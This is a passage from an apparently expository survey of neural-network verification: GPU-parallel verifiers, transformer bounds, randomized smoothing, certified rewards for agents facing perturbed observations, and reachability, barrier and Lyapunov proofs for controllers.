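The vision transformers also differ greatly from the models that people use. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The two-layer network classifies 59.78 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the three-layer network 62.21 percent. The radius is 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The designers then removed the images that a simple verifier could handle and those on which an attack succeeded, so the 61.5 percent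 that α,β-CROWN proved is a success rate on problems of middling difficulty rather than a certified accuracy.

Certified training makes proofs easier, but they can still take a lot of computation. On the six certifiably trained classifiers described earlier, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on up to 14.33 percent of a network's test images. Across all six networks, it spent almost 35 days of computing time on 2,994 of 60,000 images without resolving them. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this problem set, argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. An agent that acts several times a second cannot wait 1,000 seconds for each certificate. Its engineers would have to compute certificates in advance for inputs they had chosen, or use a much faster but looser method while the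 agent runs.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Memory, like time, limits how far certification scales. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs) and normally need the network's weights and their own working data to fit on one device. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Companies that train large models split them across many GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of the standard schemes for splitting models to verification and tested both on two GPUs.

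Tensor parallelism divides the multiplication inside each layer, so that each GPU holds half of the weights and half of the verifier's working matrices. For a network with the layer just described, peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. However, tensor parallelism also loosens the bounds. To bound a unit in the middle of the network, CROWN must trace its dependence back to the inputs, and here each trace would require the GPUs to exchange data. Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoided the exchange by using interval bounds for those units, which loosened the bounds of the six-layer digit classifier by hundreds, as described earlier. Such bounds are still sound, but they are too loose to show that one score exceeds another.

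Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of weights among GPUs. Each GPU keeps a share of every layer's weights, and the GPUs assemble each full layer just before using it and discard it right after. Since the arithmetic does not change, the bounds matched those from a single GPU bit for bit. On the widest networks, memory use before the calculation fell by 80 to 90 percent, but peak memory during the calculation fell by only 34 to 39 percent because each GPU still holds the working matrices in full. For layers of 1,024 units or fewer, the saving was negligible.

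These savings come from incomplete verification with CROWN. In branch-and-bound, the weights account for little of the memory used. α-CROWN stores an adjustable slope for each undecided unit, with a separate set of slopes for each output property and each of the hundreds or thousands of cases processed together. The six-layer digit classifier has about 1.5 megabytes of weights but needed about 1.5 gigabytes for slopes. Dividing the weights over two GPUs slightly raised peak memory, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes on each. One of the competition's vision transformers, with only 0.3 megabytes of weights, used 1,020 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. That would let a verifier hold more cases at once, but it would not reduce the total number of cases.

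### Transformers and language models

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, reads its input as a list of tokens, which may be pieces of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers let each token draw information from the others. For each pair of tokens, the layer multiplies two lists of numbers to get a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to form a weighted average. The multiplication and softmax are awkward for verifiers built around ReLU, a function of one input, because both operations combine several inputs.

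Consider first a product xy, with x and y both somewhere in [−1, 1]. Verifiers such as CROWN need a flat upper bound, and two equally good ones are

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1.

At x = 1, y = −1, the true product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At x = −1, y = 1, the two values are reversed. Earlier transformer verifiers always used the same one of these bounds. Taking the smaller bound at every point would be tighter, but the result would no longer be a single plane, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the network.

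Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the smaller of a and b as a − ReLU(a − b). They can then use existing ReLU techniques, including the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, to choose a good flat bound for each case. They tested the method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, and it gave tighter results on most of the 1,400 tasks. Even so, they describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

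The softmax step has a neater solution. Suppose we know only that each score lies in some interval, and we need the lowest possible value of the weighted average. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that this minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, but only K + 1 need checking. If we sort the tokens from lowest to highest by the value each contributes, the minimum comes from setting scores to their upper limits up to some point in the list and to their lower limits after it. For example, if two tokens contribute 0 and 1 and both scores lie in [−1, 1], the minimum is about 0.12, with the first score at 1 and the second at −1.

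No method can get a better bound from the score intervals alone. The improvement over CROWN is large on small models that classify handwritten digits from image patches. The percentages below are shares of correctly classified images, and the radius is on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Digits | Patches | Radius | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
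| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The last two rows show how little can be certified even on an easy machine learning task, telling ten digits apart. At a radius of 0.03, the better verifier certifies about one image in eighty. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also ran a test on synthetic attention problems of increasing length, at a radius of 0.02. The certified share was 18 percent with 4 tokens, 5.3 percent with 8 and 0.7 percent with 16. With 32, 64 or 128 tokens, the method certified none of 600 trials. Length alone does not determine the certified share, since the digit models with 49 patches did better than those with 16. But the softmax step is already exact given its intervals, so any further gain has to come from information the intervals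 leave out, such as how one change to the input moves many scores together. Losing this information also made interval bounds too loose for the cart.

Whole-network certificates of this kind are still out of reach for language models that generate text. Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that current verifiers do not scale to the full model, so they certify one layer at a time. They study simple networks trained to imitate part of a language model so that people can interpret what the model represents. For a given layer, their verifier proves that the imitation differs from the original by at most δ over a set of possible internal values. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they proved a δ below 1 for one such imitation at layer 1, but the bounds were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger true differences in those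 layers, so the bounds did not grow only because the verifier became looser.

A certificate for one layer may not cover every permitted input, which limits any claim about behavior. A full proof for layer 6 would start from the permitted changes to the input and enclose their effects through every earlier layer. Ladner and Althoff present that calculation as a goal for future work. They instead run altered sentences through the model and take the smallest convex region around the resulting values at layer 6, so some permitted inputs could produce values outside it. Better verifiers would not be enough, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21 percent of the time, and the model cannot be certified as robust to a change that alters its prediction.

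Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026), from the group behind the NeuralSAT verifier, is a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models", in the words of its title. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as the boxes used in interval bounds, that a verifier uses to enclose sets of possible values. Certifying a whole language model requires a suitable domain, but having one does not guarantee that the bounds will be tight enough.

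The competition includes a language task, and the competing tools settled all 1,080 of its problems. But the network they checked has only one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier takes those numbers as given, so the proof covers only the last and smallest part of the system.

### Randomized smoothing

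Randomized smoothing avoids all of these difficulties because it needs only the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. It therefore applies equally to a transformer, a network of unknown design or a program that is not a neural network.

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input x and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g keeps that label for every change with ℓ₂ length less than

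radius = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. For p = 0.5, the radius is zero.

The formula comes from working out the worst possible f. An adversary who moves the input a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The classifier that loses the top label fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the cloud's center and is Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ away after the shift, so the top label keeps its majority as long as this number is positive. Any real classifier does at least as well, so the proof needs no information about the network.

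Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The true p could still be below 1, because a label with probability p would win every time with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.001, for 99.9 percent confidence, gives a lower bound of 0.99993 and a radius of 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence. Ten million unanimous samples would raise the maximum only to 4.8σ. A larger σ raises it in proportion, but the network then has to recognize its input through more noise, which reduces its accuracy.

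On ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 percent of test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Bound propagation had produced no comparable result on ImageNet. Each certificate requires 100,000 runs of the network, which would take 100 seconds at one millisecond per run. An agent that made ten decisions a second and needed a new certificate for each would have to run its network a million times a second.

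Smoothing also gives a slightly different guarantee from the certificates discussed so far. The guarantee applies to g, not to the original classifier f, so the deployed system has to take the noisy vote as well. Each certificate also holds only with high probability. At 99.9 percent confidence, an agent that makes a million decisions could rely on as many as a thousand invalid certificates. This second problem is fairly easy to fix. Allowing each certificate an error probability of one in a billion keeps the chance of any error over the million decisions below 0.1 percent, and it lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

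High-dimensional inputs are a more serious problem when the perturbation set allows a small change to every value at once, as under the ℓ∞ norm. If each of d values changes by ε, the ℓ₂ length of the change is ε√d. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. The radius of 1.16 from the example then covers a change of only 0.003 in each value, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To cover 8 steps, the ℓ₂ radius would have to be 12.2. Because the radius is capped at 3.8σ, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white and too much for any classifier to recognize the image.

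Three papers from 2020 largely rule out a kind of noise that scales better than Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues) considers a broad class of distributions that add noise to each value independently and alike. It proves that the largest ℓ∞ radius any of them can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the rate Gaussian noise already achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues) drops the restriction to independent noise. It shows that noise able to certify a radius ε for every classifier must have a standard deviation of at least the order of ε√d in 99 percent of the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues) reaches the same rate by a different route and identifies the assumption behind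 it, which is that the certificate uses only how often each label appears under noise. A method that used further facts about the classifier could do better, but would have to give up some of the generality that makes smoothing easy to apply to large networks.

The penalty is mild for agents with few sensors. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so dividing 1.16 by √5 leaves 0.52 for each. But complete verifiers already check networks this small in seconds, with certainty and without adding noise. Smoothing is most needed for large networks that take images as input, where a useful ℓ∞ radius requires so much noise that the images become unusable.

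## Certified actions and rewards when an agent's observations are perturbed

The certificates described so far cover one output at a time. Since 2019, researchers have adapted bound propagation and randomized smoothing to agents that make many decisions in a row. Some of these new certificates cover the total reward of an episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish.

### An adversary that alters only what the agent sees

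The usual model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. At step t, the environment is in state s_t, but an adversary adds a perturbation δ_t to the agent's observation, so the policy picks the action a_t = π(s_t + δ_t). The reward and the next state depend on a_t and the true state s_t, so the adversary can do harm only by misleading the agent. For example, if the cart that turns back at 8 is really at 8.4, an adversary can lower its reading to 7.9 and make it move forward once more.

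There are two common ways to limit the adversary. A per-step limit requires each δ_t to have length at most ε. An episode budget B limits all the perturbations together:

√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … ) ≤ B.

If every one of H perturbations has length ε, their combined length is ε√H. A budget of B = 0.2 spread evenly over 500 frames allows 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, per frame. But the adversary can instead use the whole 0.2, about 22 times the even share, on the single frame where a mistake does the most harm.

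Even 0.2 is a small change to an image. Atari experiments usually use grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a frame, a change of 0.2 alters each pixel by 0.0024, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same change concentrated on one pixel would alter it by 51 steps.

### Certifying each action

Most of this work concerns agents that choose actions with a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward of each available action. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

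CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How presented in 2019, chooses actions more cautiously. The true state must lie within ε of what the agent observes. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) explain in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, CARRL uses bound propagation to find the lowest value each action could have across all states in that range, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose a left turn has an estimated value of 10 and a right turn 8, but their lowest possible values in that range are 2 and 6. CARRL would turn right, whereas an ordinary agent would turn left.

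The guaranteed 6 is a bound on the network's estimate. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) points out that this does not bound the reward the agent will receive, since the network's estimate of future reward may be wrong.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify that the action stays the same. Their agent averages each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that all possible values lie between 0 and 1. No perturbation with ℓ₂ length below

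r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. As in ordinary smoothing, σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5 the radius is 0.26σ, and with q₁ = 0.9 it is 0.64σ. More noise increases the radius in proportion, but it also tends to bring the two averages closer together.

How much noise an agent can tolerate depends heavily on the task. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, Wu and colleagues used σ up to 1.0, and the certified radius of the more robust agents kept growing. In Pong, a game similar to table tennis, most agents needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell periodically. Wu and colleagues say the agent is confident at some moments, for example when the ball is flying toward the paddle.

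Many uncertified steps may be harmless. Kumar and colleagues note that in Pong, the agent's actions matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is moving away. A proof that required every action to stay fixed would fail because of steps that have little effect on the score.

### From certified actions to total reward

If ε is below the certified radius at every step of a run, no action changes. In a deterministic environment, the run and its total reward are therefore the same as without an attack. This holds even if the adversary adapts to what it has seen, because each certificate covers every perturbation up to size ε. If the adversary instead has a total budget B for the episode, every radius must exceed B, because the adversary could use the whole budget at the step with the smallest radius. Certifying a radius of 0.009 at all 500 frames would not protect against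 a budget of 0.2.

Wu and colleagues handle uncertified steps with a tree search. At each state they compute the radius at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. For a given ε, these radii determine every action the adversary might cause. The search simulates each of these actions and repeats the process from the resulting states. The lowest total reward on any branch is a lower bound on the reward under attack.

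In this search, local certificates do combine into a guarantee about trajectories, because the simulator provides the missing information about where each action leads. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, there may be 2²⁰ runs to check, or about a million. Wu and colleagues reduce the number by abandoning branches that cannot lower the bound and by reusing earlier results. Over a wide range of ε, the certified reward matched what agents earned under a real attack, so the bound could not have been tighter there. On Pong, the search produced useful bounds only for small σ and small ε.

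The search also needs a deterministic environment, where robustness can be trivial. In the first version of their paper, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) used a Pong environment that randomly makes the agent's actions "sticky". Without this randomness, they explain, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so perturbing them would have no effect.

Sampling also introduces a chance of failure at each step. Suppose that chance is at most 0.001. The union bound adds the chances across steps, which is valid whether or not the failures are independent. Over 1,000 steps it gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the failures were independent and each had a chance of exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 percent.

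"Failure" can mean that a certificate is invalid because of an unlucky sample, or that the agent takes a dangerous action. A stricter confidence level solves the first problem with little downside, as it does for classifiers, but measuring the agent's policy more precisely does not make a dangerous action less likely.

Wu and colleagues also avoid adding up steps by treating the whole episode as one input. They join all the perturbations into one long vector of length at most ε√H, and the agent adds fresh noise to each observation before acting. The reward at percentile p under attack is then at least the reward at percentile p′ without an attack, where

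p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For example, if ε√H equals σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. Wu and colleagues also bound the mean, but much more loosely. In the same example, their bound is the mean reward without an attack minus 80 percent of the gap between the lowest and highest possible rewards.

Both proofs treat the perturbations as one fixed vector, so they cover an adversary that plans the entire attack before the episode begins. A real attacker could watch the agent's actions and respond to them.

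### An adversary that learns during the episode

A two-step episode shows why it matters whether the adversary can watch the agent. The true observation is 0 at both steps, and the agent adds noise with σ = 1 each time. The agent's first action reveals whether its first noisy observation was positive. The adversary does nothing at step one. At step two, it adds 1 to the observation if the first noisy observation was positive and subtracts 1 otherwise.

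Every such episode uses a budget of exactly 1. Without the attack, the pairs of noisy observations would form a round cloud centered at (0, 0). The attack moves half of that cloud up and the other half down. The standard smoothing proof does not apply because it compares a cloud with a copy of itself shifted as a whole by a fixed distance.

Kumar and colleagues prove a version that does. Let h be any yes-or-no outcome of the whole episode, such as whether the total reward exceeds 100. If the noisy agent achieves h with probability at least p when there is no attack, then against any adversary with budget B it achieves h with probability at least

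Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The adversary may use everything that has happened so far, including the noise that the agent added at earlier steps.

An adversary that chooses at random does no better than one that always makes its most harmful choice, so the proof needs to consider only deterministic adversaries. It then works backward from the end of the episode. Once the earlier history is fixed, the remaining perturbation just shifts a Gaussian distribution. Because this distribution is the same in every direction, the worst case depends only on the length of the shift, not on its direction or how it is divided between one step and the next. The proof can therefore move the last part of the budget one step earlier without changing the worst case.

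Repeating this puts the entire budget into the first observation, before the adversary has learned anything from the agent's behavior. The attack is then a fixed shift of length B, which the standard formula covers. Therefore, no attack on any agent does more damage than a first-frame attack could do to the worst possible agent, though the first frame is not necessarily the best target in a real game.

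That worst case exists, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the agent or the game. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the agent earns a reward only if one noisy number falls below a threshold. Shifting that number by B lowers the chance of success to exactly the value in the formula. The theorem also fills the gap in Wu and colleagues' percentile bound, because setting B = ε√H gives the same formula.

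The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

| Chance of success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a certified success rate of 74 percent when the budget B equals σ, and 36 percent when B is twice σ. A larger σ reduces B/σ but usually lowers the success rate in the first column.

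Kumar and colleagues' method, policy smoothing, gives a guarantee about whole trajectories. It doesn't certify any single action, and an attack may change many actions along the way. To estimate p, they run the noisy agent for thousands of episodes. To bound the mean reward, they apply the formula to the chance of exceeding each possible total reward and combine the results.

### Why long episodes are hard to certify

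Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In Cartpole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, it has 999 steps to drive a weak car up a hill. Freeway was limited to 250 steps, and their version of Pong ended after one goal, usually after about 100 steps. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified mean reward against every possible attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under one practical attack.

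The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 goals. The formula allows for a worst case in which one perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, a misleading frame may make the agent concede one goal, but the next round is almost a fresh start. To keep doing the same damage in each round, an adversary needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

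Suppose an adversary can perturb an agent's observations by up to 0.5σ in each round, and the agent achieves some goal with probability 0.95 when there is no attack. If the goal takes one round, the formula gives a certified probability of 0.87. If it takes 21 rounds, the adversary's total budget is 0.5σ√21, or about 2.3σ, and the certified probability falls to 0.26.

If an agent's sensors may be off by ε at every step, the budget ε√H grows for as long as the agent runs. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, consider an agent that would succeed with probability 0.95 without perturbations, however long the task. Its certified probability of success drops below one half after about 1,080 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten decisions a second.

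### Attempts to raise the certified reward

Policy smoothing works with any policy, but some policies have much better certificates than others. The usual way to improve them is to train the agent on noisy observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds an objective that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Adding it directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate rewards. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the usual way, and the main network learns to imitate that network's choices while widening the gap.

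The improvement was largest in a version of Cartpole where the agent sees the last five frames. At σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified mean reward for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. It also clearly outperformed ordinary noisy training in Highway, a driving simulation. The gains on Atari games were smaller. The table gives the budgets where the gains were most noticeable, with pixel values again scaled from 0 to 1.

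| Task | Noise σ | Budget B for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Pong, one round | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0 to 0.30 |

At the upper end of the range for Freeway, B is at least four times σ, so an outcome with probability 0.95 would have a certified probability below 1 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified reward falls quickly toward zero as the budget grows. Their agents did better under real attacks than the certificates guarantee, partly because the attacks did not concentrate their budget on the most damaging moments.

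Over 10,000 episodes of Cartpole, Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest gap between the values of the two best actions. The gap was zero with ordinary noisy training and never more than about 0.0002 with CAMP. Even the agents trained with CAMP sometimes came very close to choosing a different action, so a proof that required every action to stay fixed would allow almost no perturbation. Yet CAMP still produced useful bounds on the total reward. A reward guarantee therefore does not require stable actions at every step, just as the cart did not need them to stay safe.

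ReCePS, which Mu, Marcolino and colleagues presented in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2024), bounds the mean reward in another way. An attack changes the probabilities of different trajectories, and the budget limits how far those probabilities can move. ReCePS measures this distance with a divergence, then finds the lowest mean reward of any distribution within that limit. The bound is valid but can be loose, because the set may include distributions that no adversary could produce. According to Li and colleagues, the method also covers ℓ₁ budgets, which limit the sum of all changes, and ℓ₀ budgets, which limit how many values change.

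The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of divergence. For ℓ₁ budgets, Li and colleagues use total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. With a budget of σ, this is at most 0.38, so an outcome with probability 0.95 is guaranteed to keep a probability of at least 0.57. Policy smoothing's ℓ₂ guarantee also applies to this budget, because a perturbation's ℓ₂ length is never more than its ℓ₁ length, and it keeps the probability at 0.74 or higher.

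Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to agents that should avoid risk. They replace the mean of the total reward X with

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where β is negative.

For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalizes unpredictable rewards. At β = −0.6, an agent that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5, while an agent that earns 0 or 1 with equal chance scores 0.43. To simplify the calculation, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary alters only the first observation. A theorem by Kumar and colleagues supports treating this as the worst case for Gaussian noise, but other noise would need its own proof.

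The method was tested on Cartpole, the simulated moon landing Lunar Lander, and a problem of deciding when to repair a machine. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary mean, and especially for larger budgets. But too much caution lowered them again. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

The machine problem suggests why. An early repair costs 2, while waiting until the machine is almost worn out costs 5. A cautious agent repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so a reading that understates the wear will less often delay a needed repair. But an agent that is too cautious pays for many unnecessary repairs.

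### When reward and safety differ

A reward certificate supports a claim about safety only if the reward measures safety. In Cartpole it does, because the agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so a full score of 200 means the pole never fell. In Freeway the agent controls a chicken and earns a point for each crossing, and a car that hits the chicken only pushes it back. An agent with a guaranteed score of four crossings could therefore still be hit several times.

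Penalizing accidents in the reward helps, but a guaranteed minimum mean reward can still allow them. Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of at most 100 per episode, a collision reduces its reward by 50, and a certificate guarantees a mean of at least 90 under attack. If the robot collides in a fraction q of episodes, its mean reward is at most 100 − 50q, so q could be as high as 0.2. A penalty of 1,000 would limit q to 0.01 if the guaranteed mean stayed at 90.

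But a larger penalty also widens the range of possible rewards, and Wu and colleagues' bound on the mean loosens in proportion to that range. However large the penalty, the bound can therefore never guarantee a collision rate below 0.8ε√H/σ, which is 40 percent when ε√H = σ/2. A risk-averse objective gives rare disasters more weight, but it also accounts for collisions only through the reward.

Policy smoothing can certify outcomes other than reward, because h can be any yes-or-no outcome. Kumar and colleagues use it to certify that the car reaches its destination in Mountain Car. The outcome could also be "the agent never enters an unsafe state", which would make the result a behavioral guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

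For safety, that probability usually has to be very close to 1, which takes many episodes to establish. If an agent completes 10,000 episodes without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance of a safe episode is at least 0.9997. Under an attack with a budget of σ, the certified chance is 0.9925, which allows up to one accident in about 133 episodes. To certify a rate of one in a million at the same budget, the accident rate without an attack would have to be below about 4.4 in a billion. Establishing that at 95 percent confidence would take nearly 700 million episodes without an accident. Those episodes would also have to come from an environment that matches the one where the agent will work, since the theorem accounts for altered observations but not for an inaccurate simulator.

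## Safety over time when the agent acts on its environment

The reward certificates in the last section rely on thousands of simulated episodes, so they hold with high probability and only for the starting conditions that the simulator produces. Control theory offers proofs that cover every starting state in a region, but these proofs require a formula for how the environment responds to each action, because that response determines the state the agent faces next.

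### How errors grow around the loop

Suppose action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a). If the policy π chooses the action, the state moves from s to g(s) = f(s, π(s)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving properties of controllers, calls g the closed-loop map.

Compare two runs from the same start, one of them undisturbed and the other with sensor errors that alter the agent's actions. Let d(t) be the distance between their states at step t. If g multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and each disturbance shifts the next state by at most ε, then

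d(t+1) ≤ L·d(t) + ε, and so d(t) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

With L = 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10, so the error stays below 10ε however long the agent runs. With L = 1, the bound grows by ε at every step. With L = 1.1, the bound is about 16ε after 10 steps and about 138,000ε after 100.

A local certificate helps to find ε, because it limits how much a sensor error can change the action. It does not determine L, which also depends on the environment. Consider a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. Its tilt s grows by 20 percent per step if the motor does nothing, and the motor can shift the tilt by a, so the next tilt is 1.2s + a. The policy multiplies the sensor reading by −k. If the reading is off by e, the next tilt is

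1.2s − k(s + e) = (1.2 − k)s − ke.

With k = 0.3, L is 0.9, and a sensor error of up to 1 degree shifts the next tilt by at most 0.3 degrees. The total error therefore stays below 3 degrees. With k = 0.1, the same sensor error shifts the next tilt by at most 0.1 degrees, because it changes the policy's action by only a third as much. But L is now 1.1, so the error can pass 45 degrees within 41 steps and the robot can fall, even though this policy has the better local certificate.

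Bounding the policy and the environment separately also works poorly. For k = 0.3, the tilt contributes a factor of 1.2 and the policy a factor of 0.3, which add up to L = 1.5. The true value is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 because the motor pushes against the tilt, which separate bounds cannot capture. Interval bounds lose the same kind of information inside a network.

An agent can also be safe when L is large. The cart that turns back at 8 moves from 7.9 to 8.9 and from 8.1 to 7.1. Two positions that start 0.2 apart end up 1.8 apart, nine times as far, yet the cart never hits the wall. Many safety proofs therefore use a set of states instead of the distance between two runs.

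### Reachable sets

The reachable set R_t contains every state the system could be in at step t. R₀ is the set of permitted starting states, and R₁ contains g(s) for every s in R₀ under every allowed disturbance. Repeating this gives R₂, R₃ and so on. The agent is safe for T steps if none of the sets from R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state.

A neural network verifier can compute an outer bound on each set much as it bounds a network's outputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues give the verifier α,β-CROWN a box of starting states and the formula for g. The verifier returns a box guaranteed to contain every next state, and that box becomes the input for the next step.

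The boxes can grow even when the set of possible states does not. Suppose a state has two coordinates and rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, so it never gets farther from the origin. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square, and the next step starts from that larger box. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times as wide as at the start.

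*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by using sets that record how the state and the control input depend on each other. The tool can also compute exact reachable sets for some systems, but each ReLU may split a set in two, so the number of sets grows quickly over time. Replacing all the pieces with a single box at each step is faster but again makes the result looser.

A calculation of this kind normally covers a fixed number of steps. If the balancing robot with k = 0.3 starts within 1 degree of upright, its tilt is within 1.2 degrees after one step and 1.38 after two. This bound keeps growing toward 3 degrees but never reaches it. If the robot falls at 5 degrees, the sets of possible tilts at every step are safe, but checking them one by one would never end.

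### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the endless sequence with one set that the system never leaves. It assigns a number B(s) to every state and must meet three conditions:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state.
2. B(s) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B(s) ≥ 0, B is also at least 0 at the next state, for every allowed disturbance.

The states with B(s) ≥ 0 then form a forward invariant set that includes every starting state and no unsafe state. For the robot, B(s) = 3 − |s| works. From a tilt of 3 degrees, the next tilt is at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 = 3 degrees, and the bound is lower for smaller tilts.

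The third condition is easier to state for a system that moves continuously. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2018) requires B to be rising wherever it equals 0, which is the boundary of the set. The state can't leave the set without crossing this boundary, and at the boundary it always moves back inside. A system that moves in steps could jump over the boundary, so its condition has to hold throughout the set.

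Ratschan also proves that a barrier function exists for every continuous system that is safe with some margin, if the safe states form a bounded region and the starting states do not touch the unsafe ones. The margin means that the system would stay safe even if its velocity were off by a small fixed amount at every moment. Some safe systems without this margin have no barrier function. The method can therefore succeed in principle on any system an engineer would want to rely on, but the theorem gives no practical way to find B.

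### Lyapunov functions

Barrier functions prove that an agent avoids unsafe states, while Lyapunov functions prove that it settles at a target state s*, such as a drone hovering at a chosen point. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at s* and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

V(g(s)) < V(s) at every state s other than s*.

For the robot with k = 0.3 and a perfect sensor, V(s) = s² falls to 81 percent of its previous value at each step. With k = 0.1, V rises to 121 percent, so the condition fails.

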